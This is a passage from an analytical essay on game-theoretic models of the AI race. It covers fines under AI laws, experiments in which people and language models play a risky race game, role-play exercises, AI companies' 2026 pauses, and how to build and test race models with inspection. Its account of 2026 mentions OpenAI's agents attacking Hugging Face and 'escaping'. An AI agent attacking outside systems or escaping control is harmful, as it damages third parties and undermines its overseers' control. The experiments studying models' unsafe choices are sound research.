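Most laws don't change the prize, but they change the payoff for taking risks while others are careful. In the Han model with a risk of 60%, a lone unsafe developer gets about 10 more per round than it would by staying safe. Over the 67 rounds it needs to finish, this adds up to about 7% of the prize. An expected penalty above this amount would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. For safety to spread by imitation, the expected penalty would have to be about 13% of the prize. If the prize represented $100 billion in profits, the two penalties would be roughly $7 billion and $13 billion.

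California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. That fine alone hardly alters the temptation to race for such a large prize. But the Act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. This changes what rivals and the public know and gives a company's promises some legal force, although a company can still promise little. Under the European Union's AI Act, the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could therefore have to pay $1.5 billion, a larger deduction but still well short of $7 billion.

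Liability can deter unsafe deployment even when fear of a shared disaster does not, because in Tan's model the shared disaster cancels out of the decision, while a penalty that falls only on the culprit does not. In the earlier example with a disaster of −9, deploying first was the better choice whenever the system's value was above 1.25. A penalty of 9 on whoever deploys an unsafe system would raise that threshold to 3.5. No player would then deploy a system whose expected value, leaving the penalty aside, was negative. The penalty would be hard to collect after a disaster that ruined everyone, including the courts, so for the worst cases the law has to act earlier, by penalising near misses or failures to take precautions.

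The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is not a law and sets no penalties. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it does not mention speed and each lab gains as much as before from going faster. In his model, labs respond by racing harder to the extra safety work that better audits might bring about. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the share spent on capability would rise from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. Making the accord's four steps compulsory would not change this, since labs would still be free to choose their speed.

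A rule on speed would have to take account of competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back. Even the regular meetings on safety standards promised in the accord may raise antitrust concerns. Gan points out that the US Department of Justice judges qualifying joint research and standard-setting case by case, and he suggests treating agreements on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. Until the law is clear, the legal risk of agreeing to slow down lowers companies' payoff from mutual restraint.

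## How people, language models and AI companies behave in races

Fines and agreements can slow a race only if people respond to them roughly as players do in the game-theoretic models, by copying successful players or working out their best response. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people respond this way by having them play a version of Han and colleagues' game for money.

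### A race between paid volunteers

They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time at some stage. Each participant ran an imaginary company and raced against one other participant. In every round, each chose either Safe, which moved their company forward by 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it by 1.5 steps. They chose at the same time, but between rounds each could see the other's last move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds on average.

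Each round paid between 0.6 and 2.4 units, by the same rules as in Han and colleagues' example, so Unsafe always earned more than Safe. The player who had made the most progress by the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, which was split if players tied. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose both the prize and all round earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the participant's group. The loser faced no such risk and kept all round earnings.

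If players could only be always safe or always unsafe, their expected total payoffs would be:

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always safe against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Game | Deadlock | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |

With these two strategies, mutual racing is the only equilibrium when the maximum risk is below about 52%. Between 52% and 92%, mutual racing and mutual safety are both equilibria, and above 92%, mutual safety is the only one. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the maximum risk is between about 13% and 52%, so none of the three groups played one.

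The predictions change if players can react to each other. Against a rival that is always safe, a player can choose Unsafe once and Safe from then on. It wins by half a step, and in a nine-round race its risk is only one ninth of the maximum. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, this strategy earns about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for always being safe, so unconditional safety is never an equilibrium. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore add two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, players in equilibrium are unsafe in every round. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and copy each other, so they are always safe. Against a rival that is always unsafe, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind and keeps about 17 units. That is more than the 7 it would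 expect from always being unsafe, because only the winner faces the risk.

In a population whose members copy successful players, the four strategies should therefore produce a sudden drop in Unsafe choices as the maximum risk rises. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the predicted share of Unsafe choices is 99% at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and only 2% at 90%. From the second round on, however, the participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups.

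Fernández Domingos and Han had announced the comparison between 60% and 90% before collecting data, and they found no difference. They added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe more often, a statistically significant difference. Their evolutionary model fits these results best when players barely respond to success. In that setting, a player who sees another earning 10 units more copies it only 52% of the time, hardly more than chance. A model with so much noise is little help in predicting how a fine or a subsidy would change behaviour.

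Participants' risk preferences did not explain their choices either. Before the race, each participant had picked one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

### Reacting to a rival and falling behind

The best predictor of a participant's choice was the rival's previous move. In an analysis that estimates each influence separately, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later. People behave similarly in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where many copy the other player's last move. These findings support models in which rivals observe and respond to each other over models in which each side chooses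 once.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, players' odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and is not significant if the analysis leaves out the first-round choice (p = 0.11). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han present all the results about rivals' moves and race position as exploratory, and warn that they do not establish causes.

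If the effect of falling behind is real, it matters for the debate about publishing capabilities, because the case for openness rests partly on the idea that a side takes fewer risks when it learns that it is behind. Some of these participants seem to have taken more risks instead, although they were rarely so far behind that they couldn't catch up.

The experiment also leaves out the main danger in many AI race models. A setback hurt only the winner, so participants never had to consider a disaster that would also ruin their rival and everyone else. Every participant had a competitor, so the results cannot show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition. Company leaders deciding over months, with advisers and billions of dollars at stake, may not behave like strangers playing for £2.

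### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues gave the same game to large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. They tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each playing against a copy of itself. The table compares five of them with people and with the evolutionary prediction:

| Share of Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
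|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which chose Unsafe in 22% of the first five rounds, and Claude Opus 5, which did so in 33%. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk, 10%, and almost never at the highest. Its average implies that it was also nearly always safe at 60%. Two players do best together by making these same choices, earning 61 units each if both choose Unsafe at 10% and 59 each if both are safe at the higher risks. However, Opus 5 was playing against a copy of itself, which may make it easier to settle on the same choice than with a stranger.

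GPT-5.4 nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but for different reasons. Pham and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each group to predict its next choice. The rival's previous move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people, but only 7% for GPT-5.4 nano. Of the seven language models, Claude Sonnet 5 was the most similar to people on this measure, at 51%, although it chose Unsafe much less often than they did.

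People also varied far more than any single model. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of each player's race into eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among people, while every race by Opus 5 fell into one of two, both of which began with mutual safety. Using copies of one language model to represent a group of human decision-makers would therefore miss most of this variation.

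They also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two OpenAI models. In Han and colleagues' theory, unsafe development spreads more easily in larger groups. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time as the group grew, and GPT-5.4 nano 84%, 87% and 84%, so neither followed a steady trend. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so the effect of group size can't be isolated. GPT-5 nano was unsafe in 20% of its choices when it was leading and 33% when it was last. But when the instructions described the company's head as a risk-taker, the order reversed, with 63% unsafe choices when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because players who often choose Unsafe tend to move into the lead.

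Across the models tested, changing the description from the most cautious to the most daring raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured taste for risk made almost no difference. A sentence in the instructions can therefore affect a language model's choices more than the payoffs do.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail with a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. In a separate test, showing a model the immediate consequences of each move raised its share of Unsafe choices from 52% to 61% under the same rules. The results describe how these systems respond to particular instructions, but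 they are poor evidence of what a company or government would do, or of how an AI system would behave if it actually ran one.

### Role-playing a race

Players in these experiments had only two options. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about AI, players can also negotiate, spy, impose sanctions or go to war. Four teams usually represent two governments and two technology companies. In each turn, a team divides up its research effort and chooses up to two policy actions, which it can invent and keep secret. The teams commit to their moves at the same time, and a facilitator decides what happens. Each team has its own goals, but in some outcomes every team loses.

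Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) ran 43 of these games between September 2020 and July 2024 and draw lessons from them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. The companies generally ended up racing. They often stressed safety to governments but gave it less priority internally. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation, but players usually cooperated only when a government stepped in, for example by nationalising a company or partnering with it. Even after players agreed to slow down, deception was common and trust was hard to maintain.

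These games suggest that simple models leave out moves that matter. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. In races, the players often split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side used military force to stop the other from deploying its most advanced AI. Disrupting the chip supply slowed progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. Several teams often reached the most advanced level of AI at the same time, which casts doubt on the idea of a single winner.

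However, the exercise has serious weaknesses as evidence about the real world. The three facilitators designed the game, decided the results of the players' actions and then helped write the paper about it. They had completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. The participants were mostly interested in AI, and at least 39 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so. One purpose of the game is to teach people about catastrophic risks, and a group that comes to learn about the dangers of a race may well act one out. The exercise is therefore more useful for finding moves that a modeller has overlooked than for estimating how often real players would make them.

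### What the companies said and did in 2026

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote both men and read this as a sign that each company would slow down if its rivals did, as in a stag hunt. But Amodei's worry about enforcement could also mean that some company would gain by breaking a joint pause. For that company the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, even if everyone sincerely preferred a pause to a race.

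Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February it weakened that promise and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This fits Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a leader can reasonably hold back even if a laggard races, but an evenly matched rival cannot.

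In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Such pressure exists in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. The signers' employers may also have wanted something different.

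Some development slowed that summer. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the comparison was imperfect because the AI companies had no formal agreement.

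On 12 September, Amodei called for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours, even if it meant slower growth. Amodei had committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. President Trump rejected the call. Later that month, OpenAI paused more of its training after further incidents with its agents.

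The companies continued to release new models. According to the blogger thezvi's *AI #196*, by late November OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and Google had released Gemini Neon. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he said that no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first, and was moving dozens of engineers and more than 100 other employees to safety and security work. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said that the delay would last longer if security had not improved enough by January.

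A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the limit as safety methods improve. The longer Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, reports that OpenAI wants common rules because cautious companies would otherwise lose to reckless ones. OpenAI also proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways, so rivals could not easily use it to check on one another. Amodei wants Congress to make the rules compulsory because he thinks nothing else will ensure that everyone complies.

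### Why a pause does not rule out a prisoner's dilemma

Racing can usually be a company's dominant strategy even if the company sometimes stops training while its rivals carry on, because an incident can temporarily change its payoffs. In the original weapons game, raising the cost of building from 1 to 3 made refraining the dominant strategy. A company whose agents have just escaped may face a similar rise until it fixes the problem, because of lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its own systems. It should then pause whatever its rival does, while the rival, whose cost is still 1, should race. Once the company has fixed the problem, its cost returns to 1 and it races again.

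OpenAI's pauses fit this explanation, but a company might also pause because it is in a stag hunt or because it follows its own safety rules. To tell these explanations apart, it would help to know what a company does when nothing has gone wrong and racing would still give it an advantage. Anthropic's delay in November is more informative because Amodei ruled out an incident as the cause. The delay counts against the simplest version of the argument for racing, in which every company goes as fast as it can regardless of what the others do.

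However, the delay may have served Anthropic's own interests. The company used the time to protect its models from theft, and had repaired more than 18,000 weaknesses in its computer systems. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slower pace helps the companies financially because each new generation of models costs far more than the last. If so, a joint slowdown might benefit them for the same reason a cartel benefits its members, and they could still face a prisoner's dilemma over profits even if no one feared a disaster. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such a slowdown would be legal.

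The argument for racing assumes in part that a company that slows down alone will lose capital. Anthropic's share price rose 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay, which casts some doubt on that assumption. But on the same day a brokerage recommended the shares and the company joined a major stock index, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay.

How companies respond to one another would be a better test. In a stag hunt, a company that becomes confident that its rivals have slowed down should slow down too, while in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma it should keep racing whatever they do. The quick agreement in September and Altman's promise about evaluators seem to fit a stag hunt, but they are weak evidence, because a company gives up little by endorsing a slower pace, and letting evaluators in does not itself slow anything down. The releases in November don't prove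 that the companies broke their word, because a company can release a model that it has already trained while developing the next one more slowly. Clearer evidence of a stag hunt would be a company that extended a delay that hurt its business if its rivals joined it, and ended the delay if they didn't.

Even this test could not distinguish a stag hunt from a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which companies also match their rivals' restraint for fear of retaliation. To distinguish the two, we would need to know whether a company would cheat if its rivals could never find out.

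Different players may also be in different games. Hassabis and Amodei talk as if they were in a stag hunt, whereas a president who calls the danger a hoax does not count a shared disaster among the possible payoffs. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees with Amodei and Altman about the need to slow down. Nvidia sells the hardware for each new generation of models, so it would lose orders in a slowdown even if all the AI companies took part.

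### Racing does not show that racing pays

The companies' racing does not reveal their payoffs any more than their pauses do. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines chess champions playing furiously against one another at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their strategy is a mistake, because winning at chess earns them nothing. Similarly, many people may be building AI as fast as they can even though going fast is not in their interest.

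Grace objects to two uses of the word "race". Some people use it to justify imposing great risks on others, and some to argue that trying to persuade rivals to slow down is pointless. Both arguments require racing to be the best selfish choice, which the fact that rivals are racing doesn't establish. She compares the situation to several cities, each hauling a large wooden horse through its gates before its enemies can get one. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so seeing other cities pull theirs in gives a city no reason to want the biggest one.

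Economists often infer what people want from what they choose. This is harder in a game, because a player's choice also depends on what it expects others to do. A company that races might gain from racing whatever its rivals do, or it might want a joint pause but expect the others to refuse. It might also have misjudged the danger. These three explanations call for different remedies: changing the payoffs, building trust, and providing better information about the risks.

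The payoffs are known in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. In the group with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose Safe would each have earned 59 units. Two players who chose Unsafe at random in 56% of nine rounds, the group's average, would expect only about 30 each. Because participants chose Unsafe so often, an observer who saw only their moves might have concluded that the rules rewarded racing.

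Grace's argument does not show that the real AI race is a mistake. If powerful AI is safe enough and the winner gains enough, companies are right to think that racing is in their interest. Even in a stag hunt, holding back alone is a poor choice if a rival races. A company whose rivals will release dangerous AI anyway may have little to lose by doing the same, but it should first find out whether they would stop if it stopped.

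### How talk of a race can create one

Fernández Domingos and Han cite *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, for the related argument that the rhetoric of a race may undermine cooperation on responsible AI development. The pause model shows how this could happen. In the earlier example with a 20% chance of disaster, a government should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to pause. Suppose two governments each put this probability at 60%, so both pause. If speeches about winning the race lower both estimates to 40%, both should start racing, even though neither the technology nor what either side wants has changed. Each will then see the other's programme as proof that the speeches were right.

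Rhetoric may also change what people want. If years of talk about supremacy persuade a government that winning is worth 3 instead of 1, racing alone brings it 0.6, compared with 0 for a mutual pause. It should then race even if it is certain that its rival will not. This turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, in which reassurance from the rival no longer helps.

Describing a race as inevitable is dangerous while restraint is still possible. But if the game is already a prisoner's dilemma, talk of a race does no extra harm, because each side would have raced anyway. Tough talk can even be useful in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where two countries that both call themselves hawks leave each other alone. And if a rival really is racing, a government that refuses to say so may be unprepared.

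The experiments described here did not test this directly. Participants could not talk to each other, and all of them read instructions that described the game as a technological race. Their strong response to a rival's unsafe moves fits the idea that expectations can be self-reinforcing. An experiment could give one group the same payoffs under a neutral name, or let players make speeches before the first round, and see whether that changes how often players choose Unsafe.

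## How to build and judge a better race model

Simple models make it easier to isolate the effect of a single change, just as an experiment that changed only the name of a game would isolate the effect of the name. Subtracting 2 from three cells of the weapons matrix turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and only the accident could have caused the change. In a model with twenty components, it would be much harder to tell which one produced the result.

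### What simple models are for

*Economic Models* (Gibbard and Varian, 1978) describes an economic model as a story with a precise structure, and explains how a model can help people understand a real situation even though its assumptions are false. Some models are approximations, whose assumptions are close enough to the truth to make the conclusions roughly true. Others are caricatures, which deliberately exaggerate or isolate one feature. In Michael Spence's model of education, for example, college does nothing to make workers more productive. Spence didn't believe this, but he wanted to isolate another reason employers might pay graduates more, which is that people who manage to get a degree also tend to be good at the job.

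Many race models are caricatures. Armstrong and colleagues listed several ways to refine their 2013 model, such as giving teams imprecise information about capabilities or different levels of enmity towards different rivals, but thought the simple version was enough to yield useful insights. Gibbard and Varian suggest testing a caricature's conclusion by caricaturing the same situation differently and seeing whether the conclusion still holds. The conclusion that extra competitors make a race more dangerous holds in most versions of the 2013 model, and also in models where developers imitate one another, divide a budget between speed and safety, or choose how much computing power to spend on capability. The conclusion that secrecy is safer than openness is less robust, since adding some luck to the race can reverse it.

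A simple model also makes its assumptions easy to see. A columnist can call racing the dominant strategy without considering what a company would gain by racing after all its rivals had stopped. Anyone who fills in the four cells of a payoff table has to put a number on that gain, and readers can then check the arithmetic and dispute the number. Gibbard and Varian add that simplicity matters most when nobody has precisely measured the thing being explained, because extra detail then makes the explanation harder to grasp and may not make it more accurate. This applies to AI races, whose payoffs nobody has measured precisely.

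The economist Dani Rodrik recommends learning how different causal mechanisms work, one at a time, and then working out which of them matter in a particular setting. In the World Economic Forum's *What is dividing economists?* (2015), he compares models to maps. A cyclist and a driver need different maps of the same city, and a map that showed everything would help neither. In *Economic Models as Analogies* (2013), Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues make a more modest claim for simple models, suggesting that economists often use a model as a "theoretical case" to compare with a real problem, as they might compare a historical episode. On this view, the prisoner's dilemma is one precedent for the AI race, with no more authority than the missile race or the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

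### Choosing the wrong simple model

Rodrik concedes that choosing a model is much harder than choosing a map, and he criticises economics courses for not teaching students how to do it. His book *Economics Rules* offers some tests, which include checking a model's critical assumptions and its mechanisms, according to a review excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must Read*. A Cato Institute review uses the oil market to give an example of a critical assumption. In a competitive model, no single producer can influence the price, while in a monopoly model, producers can do so by forming a cartel. To choose between them, Rodrik would look at the number of producers, their market shares and the barriers to entry.

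The critical assumption in the argument for racing is that a player gains by racing even when its rival holds back (T > R). People who call the race a prisoner's dilemma just because a player loses if it slows down while its rival races have not checked this assumption.

Political scientists made a similar mistake when studying international cooperation. Snidal's *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) criticised a "mistaken tendency" to treat the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. It compared the dilemma with a coordination game, in which the players mainly need to settle on the same course of action, and found that the two have different solutions, which call for different international institutions. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation* gives the choice of a telecommunications standard as an example of a coordination problem.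 It also notes that earlier scholars thought cooperation was harder in situations resembling the prisoner's dilemma, and implied that these were more common in international politics. Snidal presented the coordination game as a complement to the prisoner's dilemma.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures, had a broader complaint about relying on models. In the excerpts from her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* that appear in Teaching American History's *Reflections on the Commons*, she says that a few influential models were the basis for recommending either state control or markets, and she sets out to show that other solutions exist. Later in the book, in a passage that the blogger DBx (2019) quotes, she warns that scholars who rely entirely on models come to "presume that they are omniscient observers" and then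 address their proposals to an imaginary government that can fix anything.

Both halves of this warning apply to AI. People who treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma tend to assume that the players can't change the rules, although inspections, pledges and payments would all change them. People who propose a treaty can make the opposite mistake by assuming that governments could detect every violation and would be willing to punish it.

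The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein (1991) argues in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* that a good model includes the relevant factors as the decision-makers perceive them, which need not match the physical facts. A race model may therefore need two payoff matrices for the same government, one to forecast its actions and one to advise it. If a president thinks the danger is a hoax, a forecast of what he will do should leave out the shared disaster, while advice to his country should include it if the danger is real.

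### Can a richer model prove anything?

The main objection to adding detail is that every extra parameter gives the modeller another way to reach the conclusion they wanted. The pause model already allows this with only five parameters: the values of winning, losing and disaster, and the chances that the first and second systems cause a disaster. By adjusting them, a modeller can produce any of the five standard games, from deadlock to harmony.

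Repeated games raise a related problem: they can have so many equilibria that the theory predicts very little. The folk theorem states that if players are patient enough, almost any pattern of behaviour can be an equilibrium, as long as each player's average payoff is higher than the lowest the others could force on it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves versions in which every threat is credible. In the pause model with a 5% chance of disaster, the payoffs were 0.5 for racing alone, 0 for a mutual pause, −0.45 for a mutual race and −1.4 for pausing alone. If two patient countries play this game repeatedly, any feasible pair of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium as long as both are above −0.45. The countries could pause forever, or one could race alone every tenth round while the other always pauses,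 which gives them averages of 0.05 and −0.14. Racing forever is also an equilibrium.

Assuming that players are slightly irrational does not solve this problem either. Economists had explained cooperation in long but finite games by supposing that each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is irrational. But Fudenberg and Maskin show that, however small that chance is, a modeller can support any outcome the folk theorem allows by choosing the type of irrationality.

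When a race model has several equilibria, something outside the mathematics has to determine which one the players reach. In his Nobel lecture, the game theorist Robert Aumann says that people have evolved largely successful norms of behaviour over thousands of years, and that such evolution leads to equilibrium. Governments and AI companies have had only a few years to develop norms for an AI race, so there is less reason to expect those norms to lead them to a good equilibrium.

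The objection also applies to simple models. Someone who draws a two-by-two matrix chooses its numbers and implicitly sets every missing parameter to zero. Leaving out the chance of detection, for example, means assuming that nobody will ever be caught. Still, a modeller who adds parameters should do three things to keep them under control.

One improvement is to report the range of assumptions under which a result holds. For example, "Mutual pausing is stable if the chance of disaster is above 10%" is more useful than a single payoff matrix in which pausing happens to be stable, because readers can apply their own estimates. Roussel and colleagues did this when they divided their results into four worlds.

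Another way to test a model is to change one assumption at a time and show how the answer changes. This shows which parameters matter and makes it harder to hide a convenient choice among harmless ones. It can miss interactions between assumptions, so the modeller should also change the most important parameters together.

The third is to make predictions that could fail, as the evolutionary model's predictions failed in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Anyone who uses a race model to advise a government is predicting how its rival will respond. That prediction needs checking even if, as Rubinstein holds, game theory isn't an attempt to predict behaviour.

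A modeller has to defend a race model's assumptions as well as its record of predictions. The economist Milton Friedman seemed to argue that only the accuracy of a model's conclusions matters, since no assumption is realistic for every purpose. Ignoring air resistance works for a heavy ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather. Gibbard and Varian accept the point about purposes, but reply that economists often apply models to new situations, where they can trust the conclusions only if they hold because the assumptions are roughly right. Nobody has yet seen a race to AGI finish, so a model of one is always applied to a new situation.

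### A procedure

These arguments suggest an order of work for anyone building a race model or assessing somebody else's.

1. Name the decision. "Should the United States race?" is too vague to model. "Should it sign a two-year halt on the largest training runs, with inspections?" identifies who is choosing and what the alternatives are. The details matter because, for example, the severity of losing affects agreements to go slower but not the temptation to break an agreement to stop.

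2. List the moves that the players actually have. Abraham and colleagues observe that countries often resolve security dilemmas by expanding the set of options until de-escalation becomes attractive. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, similarly describes a search for simple strategies that restructure a situation so that it has a mutually beneficial equilibrium. The list should include harmful moves such as sabotage and theft.

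3. Ask the players for their payoffs. Few officials could put a number on defeat, but they may be able to say which of two outcomes is worse, or how likely a disaster would have to be before they would stop. Their answers may surprise the modeller. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be concentrating on developing the most advanced models while China may care more about spreading their use, in which case the two countries do not want quite the same prize. Players also have reasons to mislead, so the modeller should compare what they say with what they have paid for.

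4. State who sees what, and when. This includes what each side knows about its own progress, how long it takes to notice a rival's change of course, and whether it can still respond by then.

5. Find the assumption that reverses the advice. Change each input across the range that informed people find plausible. If the recommendation stays the same, more precision about that input is a waste of effort.

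6. Gather evidence on that assumption. If several could reverse the advice, start with the one that is cheapest to investigate.

### Can inspection make a pause stable?

Suppose two countries are deciding whether to sign a mutual pause, and both think the chance of disaster is 5%. Without inspection, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that secretly races while its rival pauses gets a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0, so the pause isn't an equilibrium.

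Now add inspectors who catch secret racing with probability d. If they catch it, the rival starts racing too, early enough for the two sides to compete on equal terms. This response is credible because the rival gets −0.45 by racing and −1.4 by continuing to pause. A cheater therefore expects

0.5(1 − d) − 0.45d = 0.5 − 0.95d.

Pausing honestly has a payoff of 0, so cheating is no better than pausing once d reaches 0.5/0.95, or about 53%. Inspection changes the equilibrium without changing the technology, the danger or what either side wants.

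However, 53% is only the minimum. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, so the game is now a stag hunt, and each side also has to trust the other. Better inspection reduces the trust needed for a pause. At 60% detection, a country should pause only if it is at least 84% confident that its rival isn't secretly racing. At 80% detection it needs 42% confidence, and at 90% it needs 21%.

How much detection is needed depends heavily on the payoffs. The next table varies the chance of disaster and the payoff from losing, with winning still worth 1 and disaster −9.

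| Chance of disaster | Losing is worth 0 | Losing is worth −1 | Losing is worth −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Impossible | 82% | 27% |
| 5% | Impossible | 53% | 18% |
| 8% | 43% | 22% | 7% |
| 10% or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the middle column, raising the chance of disaster from 2% to 8% cuts the required detection rate from 82% to 22%. Experts' estimates of the danger differ by far more than this, so it would be misleading to quote 53%, the rate required at a 5% chance, as a property of the AI race. How bad disaster is assumed to be matters about as much. At a 5% chance, making disaster half as bad raises the required rate from 53% to 76%, and making it twice as bad lowers it to 5%.

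In the right-hand column, fear of losing makes a pause easier to enforce, even though it is usually an argument for racing. A cheater who gets caught enters a race that it might lose. In the two cells marked "Impossible", both sides prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause, so getting caught is no punishment. A government that is very afraid of losing shouldn't take too much comfort from the low figures, because if a cheater evades the inspectors, the country that kept its promise gets −5.2 when losing is worth −5, compared with −1.4 when it is worth −1.

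The example also assumes that inspectors never accuse an honest country. Suppose that in 10% of cases they raise a false alarm that sets off a race. Honest pausing is then worth −0.045 instead of 0, and the required detection rate rises from 53% to 57%. If there are no false alarms but the chance of disaster is 4.5% instead of 5%, the required rate is 58%. If inspectors catch 60% of cheaters, the pause survives either change alone, but it fails if both occur, because the required rate is then 62%. A modeller who changed only one input at a time would miss this failure.

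Timing is the most demanding assumption. If the rival learns of the cheating late, the cheater keeps a lead and is more likely to win the race that follows:

| Cheater's chance of winning after being caught | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 53% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 70% | 88% |
| Above about 74% | Impossible |

In the last row, a country would cheat even if it were certain to be caught. The continuous-time models of Fudenberg and Koh show how such a lead builds up during the detection lag. For this decision, evidence on how long inspectors take to find a violation could therefore matter more than evidence on how many violations they eventually find. A government could start collecting evidence on detection time before signing anything, by hiding a test facility from its own analysts and measuring how long they take to find it.

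An experiment could also test the prediction in this example. With the original payoffs, raising detection from 20% to 40% should not help make a pause stable, but raising it from 40% to 60% should make a stable pause possible. If players instead responded gradually across the whole range, the threshold would be a poor guide to the value of a small improvement in inspection.

### Repeating the game instead

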